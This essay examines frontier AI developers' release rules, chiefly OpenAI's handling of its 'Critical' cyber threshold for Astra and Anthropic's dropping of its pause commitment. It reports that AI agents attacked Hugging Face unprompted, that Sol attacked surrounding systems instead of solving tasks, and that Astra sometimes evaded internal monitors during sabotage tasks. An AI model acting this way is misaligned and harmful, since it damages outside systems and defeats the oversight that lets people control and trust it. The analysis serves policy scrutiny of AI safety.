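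OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Four days later, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several specialists thought the models had met the Critical definition, which would have required OpenAI to halt their development. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

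The case for Critical rests mainly on the second half of the definition, which covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. These agents chose to attack Hugging Face without being asked to, worked for days and used previously unknown flaws.

There are also reasons to doubt that the models crossed the threshold. The agents first got into Hugging Face with passwords and access keys that users had left exposed on the internet, so it is debatable whether they defeated a "hardened" target. The other half of the definition covers a model that can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many critical systems. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, but conceded that "of all severity levels" might require a more severe kind of flaw than the agents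 had used.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On 7 August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. This implies that it never rated the research model Critical, though it stopped all training and use of that model on 25 July.

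The rating for Sol looks defensible, since Sol played the smaller part and later did much worse than Astra on OpenAI's test of 20 browser flaws. The research model is harder to judge. OpenAI describes it as similar to Sol in scale but trained to be more persistent and to work better with other agents. Such training could plausibly make a model much more dangerous without making it larger. The framework covers significant agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what AI can do, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The group could therefore have rated the research model or decided that it needed no rating.

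The High safeguards came up again when Johnson pointed out that the models had now shown the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had found to be absent in February. OpenAI could answer that only a few staff used the research model, which is hardly large-scale internal use. On that reading, OpenAI could follow the rule exactly and still leave the model without the protection it turned out to need.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

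OpenAI tested its next model, Astra, in early August. On the evening of 6 August, it concluded from the test scores and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not specified them beforehand. It then announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements and let the rest continue.

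Whether this was the halt that the rule demanded depends on what "specified" means. If a list of controls is enough, OpenAI could have lifted the halt within hours. If the word means a complete standard, some of the work on Astra went ahead too early, because OpenAI later said that it had still been setting "higher bars" for its larger training runs. OpenAI could also argue that the clause did not yet apply, because it had only failed to rule out Critical ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development "as required" by the framework, but the rule calls for a halt.

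In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs involving Astra. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

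OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built the newer 20-flaw test. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into attacks that escaped the browser's protected area and took full control of the operating system. This evidence fits the wording of the threshold much more closely than a test score does, though it is unclear whether two systems count as "many".

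OpenAI then had to judge whether Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and decided that they did. It gave two main sets of results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful hacking requests designed to get round its training | 59 per cent | 91.5 per cent |
| Attacked surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56 per cent of tests | Never |

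Astra still complied with 8.5 per cent of the requests in the first test. OpenAI has further layers of protection behind the model, including programs that watch for misuse, so this isn't the share of attackers who would succeed. Under the framework, staff set a threshold for how well each safeguard must work. OpenAI's announcement gives Astra's score of 91.5 per cent but no threshold, so readers can't tell whether Astra passed easily, barely passed or had no threshold to meet.

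OpenAI based the second test on the Hugging Face incident, so the test is relevant. It is less reassuring about dangers unlike that incident, and a model that recognised the test as a trap would also have behaved well.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It initially limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers and added monitors that can stop the model when it seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI was therefore relying more on monitoring, even though Astra was better at evading it. On the day of the release, the company reported that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

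### Which delays did the framework cause?

OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding at the same time, and its announcement on 18 August discussed them together. Its later accounts make it possible to separate most of the delays:

| What OpenAI held back | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | Hugging Face |
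| All training and use of the research model | From 25 July | Hugging Face |
| Some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | After the incident | Hugging Face |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | From 7 August | Critical finding |
| The largest training run | Until 28 August | Probably both |
| Astra's release | Until 3 September | Probably both |

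The two-week pause seems to have been a response to the Hugging Face incident rather than to OpenAI's conclusion about Astra, although it made headlines alongside the news about Astra. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training after the incident in order to harden its systems. On 5 August, the day before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, a member of its technical staff said at a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". However, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

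The large run was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI held it back while it set higher standards for the training environment, and both events had given it reasons to do that. OpenAI has not said when it originally planned to launch Astra. The model came out 27 days after the first announcement, so the finding could have delayed the release by at most about four weeks, and perhaps much less if OpenAI had always planned to launch in late August.

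### Did the threshold change what OpenAI did?

The finding led to some changes at OpenAI. On 7 August the company extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools, a step it attributes to the finding. It also required its strictest security for all work on Astra. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen less burdensome measures. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for whatever OpenAI monitors, and moving work to more secure systems delayed research.

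Because of the threshold, OpenAI also announced the finding publicly within a day, although it had no confirmed result and no release to explain. The White House said that the company had voluntarily told it about the planned delay. In July, the published definition had allowed critics to ask OpenAI a precise question; without it, Calvin could have said only that the break-in looked bad.

The incident seems to have changed more, though. It led OpenAI to stop a whole research model and pause training across several others, neither of which the framework required. OpenAI would probably have been careful with Astra anyway, because two weaker models had just broken into another company. No one can know what OpenAI would have done in August 2026 without the framework. A fair guess is that the threshold sped up and widened precautions that OpenAI would have taken anyway, and had little effect on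 when the model came out.

OpenAI set its firmest new rule outside the framework. Its monitoring system now alerts staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is therefore the default. Before this rule, on 27 June, staff who had investigated suspicious traffic from an earlier test advised that the run did not have to stop. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after repairing a system that agents had taken over, and agents got out onto the internet the next day. An outsider with access to the logs could check whether staff had followed the new rule, which is much harder to do with a standard like "sufficiently minimize".

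### Is "cannot rule out" a workable trigger?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted when they could not rule out a dangerous ability, and this worked well for Astra. OpenAI started adding protection 25 days before it confirmed Astra's rating. If it had waited for proof, Astra would have spent most of August under weaker security while experts found that it could break into hardened systems.

"Cannot rule out" is vague about how much doubt is enough. One assessor might use it for a 2 per cent chance that a model is Critical, and another only for a 30 per cent chance. The right level depends on what the company does next. If developing a Critical model without extra protection does 20 times as much harm as needlessly halting a harmless one, a halt is worthwhile above a chance of about 5 per cent, as in the earlier release example. If stricter monitoring does only a fifth as much harm as a halt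 and gives the same protection, it is worthwhile above about 1 per cent. A company could therefore start monitoring at the lower chance and halt at the higher one. OpenAI's partial pause on 7 August looks something like this, but nobody had written the approach down beforehand.

A bigger weakness is that the company decides when to apply the test. OpenAI applied it to Astra in August, but has not published a case for ruling out Critical ability in the research model that broke into Hugging Face. If "cannot rule out" had been a written trigger for every model, OpenAI would have had to make that case in July or treat the model as Critical. Anthropic's 2025 policy had such a clause. OpenAI's framework says only that staff will start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and that the advisory group can decide when to order deeper tests of a model that may be near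 Critical.

A developer could make the trigger firmer by stating in advance what evidence would rule out an ability. For example, it might require skilled testers to spend two weeks trying to get the model to break into a hardened browser, and treat the model as Critical unless all of them failed. Others could then check whether the company had run the test. The test would sometimes be wrong, since testers can miss abilities, but it would stop a company from avoiding the threshold by not testing for the ability.

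Even a good trigger eventually stops distinguishing between models. OpenAI has no cyber level above Critical, and it will probably be unable to rule out Critical ability in any model as strong as Astra. The rating will then barely distinguish Astra from a model ten times as capable. The decision will depend on whether the safeguards are good enough, which the framework covers in the least detail. In 2025, a critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

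### Rewriting the rule at its first use

On 18 August, eleven days after the Astra finding, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the decision to models approaching or reaching thresholds that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023.

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. That was sensible, because nobody can know exactly which protections such a model will need before seeing one. But OpenAI reached the Critical threshold before making that update, so it had to work out what a Critical model required while it had one it wanted to release.

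OpenAI applied its existing definition of the threshold to Astra without loosening it to let the model through. It gave the model the highest rating and judged the safeguards under the existing text. During the case, it wrote the part that the 2025 version had left blank. In Kaplow's terms, OpenAI had a rule for when to stop but only a standard for when to start again. OpenAI might have written much the same text a year earlier, but nobody outside the company can tell because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

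OpenAI had already loosened the framework once. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it became willing to release riskier models if they had adequate safeguards. The change was smaller than it sounds, because under the older version OpenAI rated models after accounting for their safeguards, and Astra might have passed that test too. But the older version at least specified what level of remaining risk was too high.

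OpenAI appears not to have published the new framework by early December 2026. Its other publications suggest a move away from thresholds and towards templates. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections from the first research to public release, which is sensible after an incident during testing.

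It also matters who will apply the new rules. OpenAI's preparedness team assesses catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI broke up the group with the most practice at these judgements weeks before it faced the hardest one so far.

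The 2025 framework also leaves the Critical-level safeguards for biology and AI self-improvement unspecified. OpenAI promises to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate ones. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that models advance by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. If OpenAI waits until then to specify the safeguards, it will have far less time to do so than it had for Astra.

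## Should an AI developer commit to a release rule in advance?

OpenAI reached its Critical threshold before it had written down the safeguards a Critical model needs. Anthropic's policy had a similar gap. The company had described the safeguards for its third safety level, ASL-3, in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them as models approached them. On 24 February 2026 it abandoned that plan and the promise that depended on it.

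### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do, and one of what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The second list contains recommendations, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

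| | Version 2.2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for more capable models | Anthropic promised to have them in place | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry |
| If those safeguards are not ready | Anthropic holds the model back | Anthropic decides what to do and gives its reasons in a Risk Report |
| When it still promises a delay | Whenever the safeguards fall short | In two situations that depend on competitors |

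The two lists differ most for the most capable models. If a model could replace the rare experts a team would need to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers protect it even against well-funded teams, with security at roughly the fourth of the research institute RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself promises protections that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover more kinds of requests. It also promises to advise governments on spotting such threats early.

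Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, most recently with version 3.4 in July, but has not restored the old promise. In April it added a sentence confirming that it can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which it could already do.

### The case for dropping the promise

Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a financial interest in the company's success. He presented his reasons as his own views, not Anthropic's, and began with what the old rule did well.

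The rule's clearest success was in making models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. To block them, Anthropic needed its researchers to build classifiers, its engineers to run them cheaply on every relevant conversation, and other staff to help customers whose harmless requests were blocked. It also needed the companies that sell its models on their own platforms to use the same classifiers. Most of these people had other priorities. A published requirement made it common knowledge that the company had to do this, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could chase anyone who fell behind. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same resistance without something very like the rule, though he isn't sure it was worth all the effort.

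Karnofsky is an insider, and there is no comparison case to check his account against. Anthropic also credits the rule, and mentions that some other companies have since built similar classifiers. Those companies may have followed Anthropic's example, or their classifiers may be evidence that Anthropic would have built its own without the rule. Still, Karnofsky's account is believable because he describes in detail how the work got done.

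Karnofsky is less sure about the rule's effect on security. The rule led Anthropic to limit how fast data could leave its servers, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. He thinks that was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew staff away from many duller improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

For the levels above ASL-3, staff generally understood that they would have to protect the weights from hackers working for governments. RAND had written that its fifth security level was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the requirement in that time without stopping model development, perhaps for years, or slowing it so much that the effect would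 be the same. The staff preparing for these levels could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

An unreachable requirement also discouraged honesty, because Anthropic's own rule would halt the company if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but the calls were getting harder. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgements than it would like.

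Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is both ambitious and achievable. A runner trying to beat a personal record will probably run faster than one trying to beat the world record. Anthropic therefore now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals, and publicly grades its own progress on them. One goal was to find jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met this goal in October, almost three months early. The work is useful, but Anthropic chose the goal, had "moderate confidence" of reaching it, and judged the result itself.

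### Evidence that settles nothing for years

The old rule also relied on governments and competitors to act. Anthropic had hoped that when one of its models crossed a threshold, it could show them the evidence and persuade them to require the same safeguards. Anthropic says its models instead entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which left the company without a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are out by the time they finish. Nine months after Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the danger was real.

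A rough calculation shows how wide this zone can be. Suppose a company must act once it can't put the chance that a model is dangerous below 5 per cent, but governments act only when the chance reaches 50 per cent. The odds then have to rise 19-fold, from 1:19 to 1:1, before governments act. If an alarming result is twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, this takes five independent alarming results in a row, because four multiply the odds by only 16. If each study takes nine months and they run one after another, five take almost four years. These numbers are invented, but a developer that stopped at 5 per cent could easily wait years before governments agreed that it had been right to stop.

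Karnofsky and Anthropic also doubt that a pause by one company would make the world safer. Suppose Anthropic adds 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and two less careful rivals add 3 each. If Anthropic pauses, the total falls from 7 to 6. But if the rivals take over its customers and researchers, and each then adds more than 3.5 points, the pause has increased the risk. Karnofsky thinks that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. He also expects that a company that stopped to raise the alarm would look deluded in the political climate of early 2026, and that a leading company is more believable when it proposes that everyone slow down.

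He thinks a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but he has little confidence that anyone can define them beforehand, because they depend on politics and on what evidence other people would find convincing. He also didn't want to keep the promise until it came due and then drop it, because that would have taught other companies that such promises last only until they become inconvenient.

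### What the critics answer

Critics replied that a promise a company can rewrite whenever it likes only describes its present intentions. In online discussions of the change, one critic argued that a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, since they would change the policy if they didn't. On this view, Anthropic should have said in 2023 that it was publishing an internal plan for openness and was promising nothing.

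Karnofsky answers that changing the policy took effort, since he spent a year on it. That is true, but most of the effort seems to have gone into drafting the new policy and persuading colleagues. The formal steps take less work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

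The critics also say that people relied on the promise. One recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Others say that people chose jobs because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving this impression, but says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. He adds that METR's original proposal and his own 2024 paper both allowed for exceptions if competitors raced ahead. The critic who recalled the Ulysses comparison agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent but said that his colleagues had not. The critics have the stronger argument here, because someone who read "a public commitment not to train or deploy" had good reason to think that Anthropic meant to stop.

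Critics also worry about motivated reasoning. The old rule was meant to keep executives' own wishes from influencing the decision when a valuable model was ready, and version 3 hands that decision back to them. Some add that Amodei and Karnofsky stand to become very rich if Anthropic does well. Karnofsky considers the worry fair up to a point, but replies that rigid promises fail too, because staff who find a requirement unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

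Karnofsky's own evidence supports the critics more than he acknowledges. If staff felt enormous pressure to find models safe when the alternative was a pause, dropping the rule will shift that pressure to an executive who is free to decide that the benefits justify the risks, because the commercial interests are the same. Anthropic could instead have kept the commitment to pause and let outsiders, who would lose nothing by calling for a pause, decide whether a model had reached the threshold for one. That would not have solved Karnofsky's other problem, that nobody knew how to build the safeguards in time.

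Critics also objected when Anthropic cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for the change, because a leading developer helps create that climate. They wanted the company to say loudly that commercial incentives were forcing it to abandon its own safety rule and that governments should step in. Karnofsky agrees that the world cannot leave AI safety to the companies. He sees the new policy as a way to tell governments this, because it lists what the whole industry should do alongside what Anthropic can do alone.

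GovAI cautiously sides with Anthropic. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI did announce a rewrite of its framework in August, but its experience with Astra explains the rewrite better than Anthropic's example does.

### An admission that cost less

Karnofsky expected people to assess risks more honestly once their conclusions had less serious consequences. Events in November first tested this expectation. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In a document dated the day before, it had judged that its newest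 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

Anthropic made the admission even though it had narrowed the definition in July to exclude AI tools that merely keep progress from slowing down, however much they contribute. Under the old policy, a finding like this about a finished model would have required safeguards that Karnofsky thought unachievable, so Anthropic would have had strong reasons to wait for better proof. The admission therefore fits his prediction. However, Anthropic made it in a filing for its stock market listing, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits. Securities law may therefore have done as much as the new policy to prompt the admission.

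The admission had few automatic consequences. The policy's remaining duties to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross this threshold, and also depend on what competitors do.

### Exceptions for when rivals go ahead

A developer can make a conditional commitment to a release rule by writing down when it would stop following the rule. METR suggested such an escape clause in 2023. A company could continue past its own limit if other developers' work posed an unacceptable risk and the company had tried every other way of preventing that risk, including pressing hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

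The clause lets a company keep up with its rivals, but only if it makes the embarrassing public admission that there is an immediate danger. Karnofsky came to think this would not work, because a company whose evidence is inconclusive can't honestly announce an immediate danger. He also expected that nobody would do anything if a company invoked the clause. He may be right, but the admission would still have given regulators and journalists something definite to ask about, as OpenAI's Critical definition did in July.

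OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements for a kind of risk if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition ties the standard to the least careful company. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of harmful requests and a rival's block 60 per cent, OpenAI could go down to 61 per cent and still be more protective, as long as it judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

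Anthropic's clauses start from the opposite end, because they say when it would hold back:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
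| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and its safety is weak or unknown | No delay |

The last row describes the most likely situation, but it is missing from Anthropic's own table. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

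### When does a conditional promise work?

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to hold back a risky model until its safeguards are ready. In this invented example, the first number is the developer's result and the second is its rival's:

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Developer goes ahead | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The developer and its rival would each get 4 if both held back. But each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead and get 2. An unconditional promise to hold back doesn't help the developer here, because the rival will still go ahead and the developer will get 0.

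Now suppose the developer promises to hold back for as long as its rival does, and can see at once what the rival is doing. The rival gets 4 if it holds back. If it goes ahead, the developer follows and the rival gets 2. The conditional promise therefore leads the rival to hold back.

If the rival can train a model in secret, the developer may not find out in time. If *d* is the chance that the developer does find out in time, a rival that goes ahead can expect 2*d* + 5(1 − *d*), or 5 − 3*d*, which is less than 4 only if *d* is above one third. Below that, the rival will cheat and the promise fails. Imperfect verification can be enough, but without any, the conditional promise is no better than the unconditional one.

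Karnofsky objects that this game does not describe some rivals. A rival that expects to win a race, for example, might value the outcome in which both go ahead at 4.5 instead of 2. It would get at least 4.5 by going ahead and only 4 by holding back, so it would go ahead even if the developer could see everything it did. Only an outside penalty could change its choice. That penalty must exceed 0.5 if detection is certain, or 1.5 if inspectors catch only half of violations.

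A company's default when it has no evidence either way also matters. Two developers will both hold back if each waits to see the other go ahead, but both will go ahead, even if both would rather not, if each waits for proof that the other is holding back. Anthropic's second clause makes going ahead the default, since it applies only when Anthropic has "strong evidence" about all of its relevant competitors. If there are five of them and Anthropic is 90 per cent sure of each, independently, it can be only 59 per cent sure of them all.

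### Has any developer slowed down on its own?

Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow its AI development by a significant amount because of a policy like this. Less than six months later, OpenAI's framework helped delay some of its work on Astra, but only by weeks. Karnofsky was right if "significant" means months. If three weeks without the largest training run is enough, the case is only partial evidence against him, because the Hugging Face break-in had also given OpenAI a reason to hold that run back.

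The break-in also affected thinking outside OpenAI. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

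Amodei wanted governments and the other companies to join in limiting the pace of AI development, but he was not proposing to halt training. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. By December OpenAI also wanted to pace AI development, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One premise behind the rewrite, argued by Karnofsky, was that rivals would exploit a slowdown. That premise had begun to change within a year, as Anthropic's leaders publicly asked rivals to agree to slow down.

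Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for an agreement. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage in which Amodei says the company had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed the next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but the quoted passage is about training.

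No threshold in the policy required the delay, so it doesn't refute Karnofsky's prediction. It does support his claim that a company free to use its judgement may still hold back, and it lasts longer than any delay that can be traced to OpenAI's framework alone. The delay also didn't make Anthropic look deluded to investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. One morning's trading is thin evidence, but the shares would probably have fallen if investors had thought a pause ruinous.

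However, nobody outside Anthropic can hold it to the delay. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it hasn't announced what would satisfy it. Amodei makes a broader promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This has the form of an if-then commitment, but the trigger is the company's own opinion. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Without the argument, a reader can't tell what evidence would change Amodei's mind.

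### Who could hold a developer to its promise?

Anthropic has made one new promise that is easy to check. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. A waiting period is a much better subject for a firm rule than "acceptable risk" because staff can count the days, and the company can certainly comply and knows in advance what it will give up.

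A 14-day wait for each new model is a very small step, and Häggström (2026) calls it inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations of Claude models to reach the most dangerous levels. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei said would make a difference. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

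Someone also has to check that the developer waits as long as it promised. An outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's logs could see whether staff had used a new model too early. Amodei calls such evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. An organisation with evaluators in several companies could tell each one whether the others were holding back, without revealing their secrets. A company whose promise depends on what the others do would need that information. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

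Outside evaluators don't prevent a company from changing its rule. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside firm reviews roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. A company that loosens a rule before doing what the old version prohibited will pass. A developer could guard against this by letting stricter rules take effect immediately and looser ones only after, say, 90 days, and never for a model already in training. Under such a provision, Anthropic's late loosening of its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 would not have applied to Opus 4.

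Only law can penalize rivals that would race whatever anyone else did. Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal rules that states could go beyond. Karnofsky has noticed that governments are much more willing to require what companies already do than what no company has tried. If so, a developer that keeps a modest promise may do more for regulation than one that makes an ambitious promise and later withdraws it. The old policy contained both kinds of promise. Several laws now require frameworks like it, but none requires a pause at a stated threshold.

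American law would not bind developers in China. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about its offer of an agreement, and would resume slowly if negotiations failed. Karnofsky expected a lone pause to weaken the company that tried it, while Lifland expects a pause to make an agreement easier to reach. Anthropic's delay is too short to settle this disagreement, but its competitors' actions before January will be some of the first real evidence.
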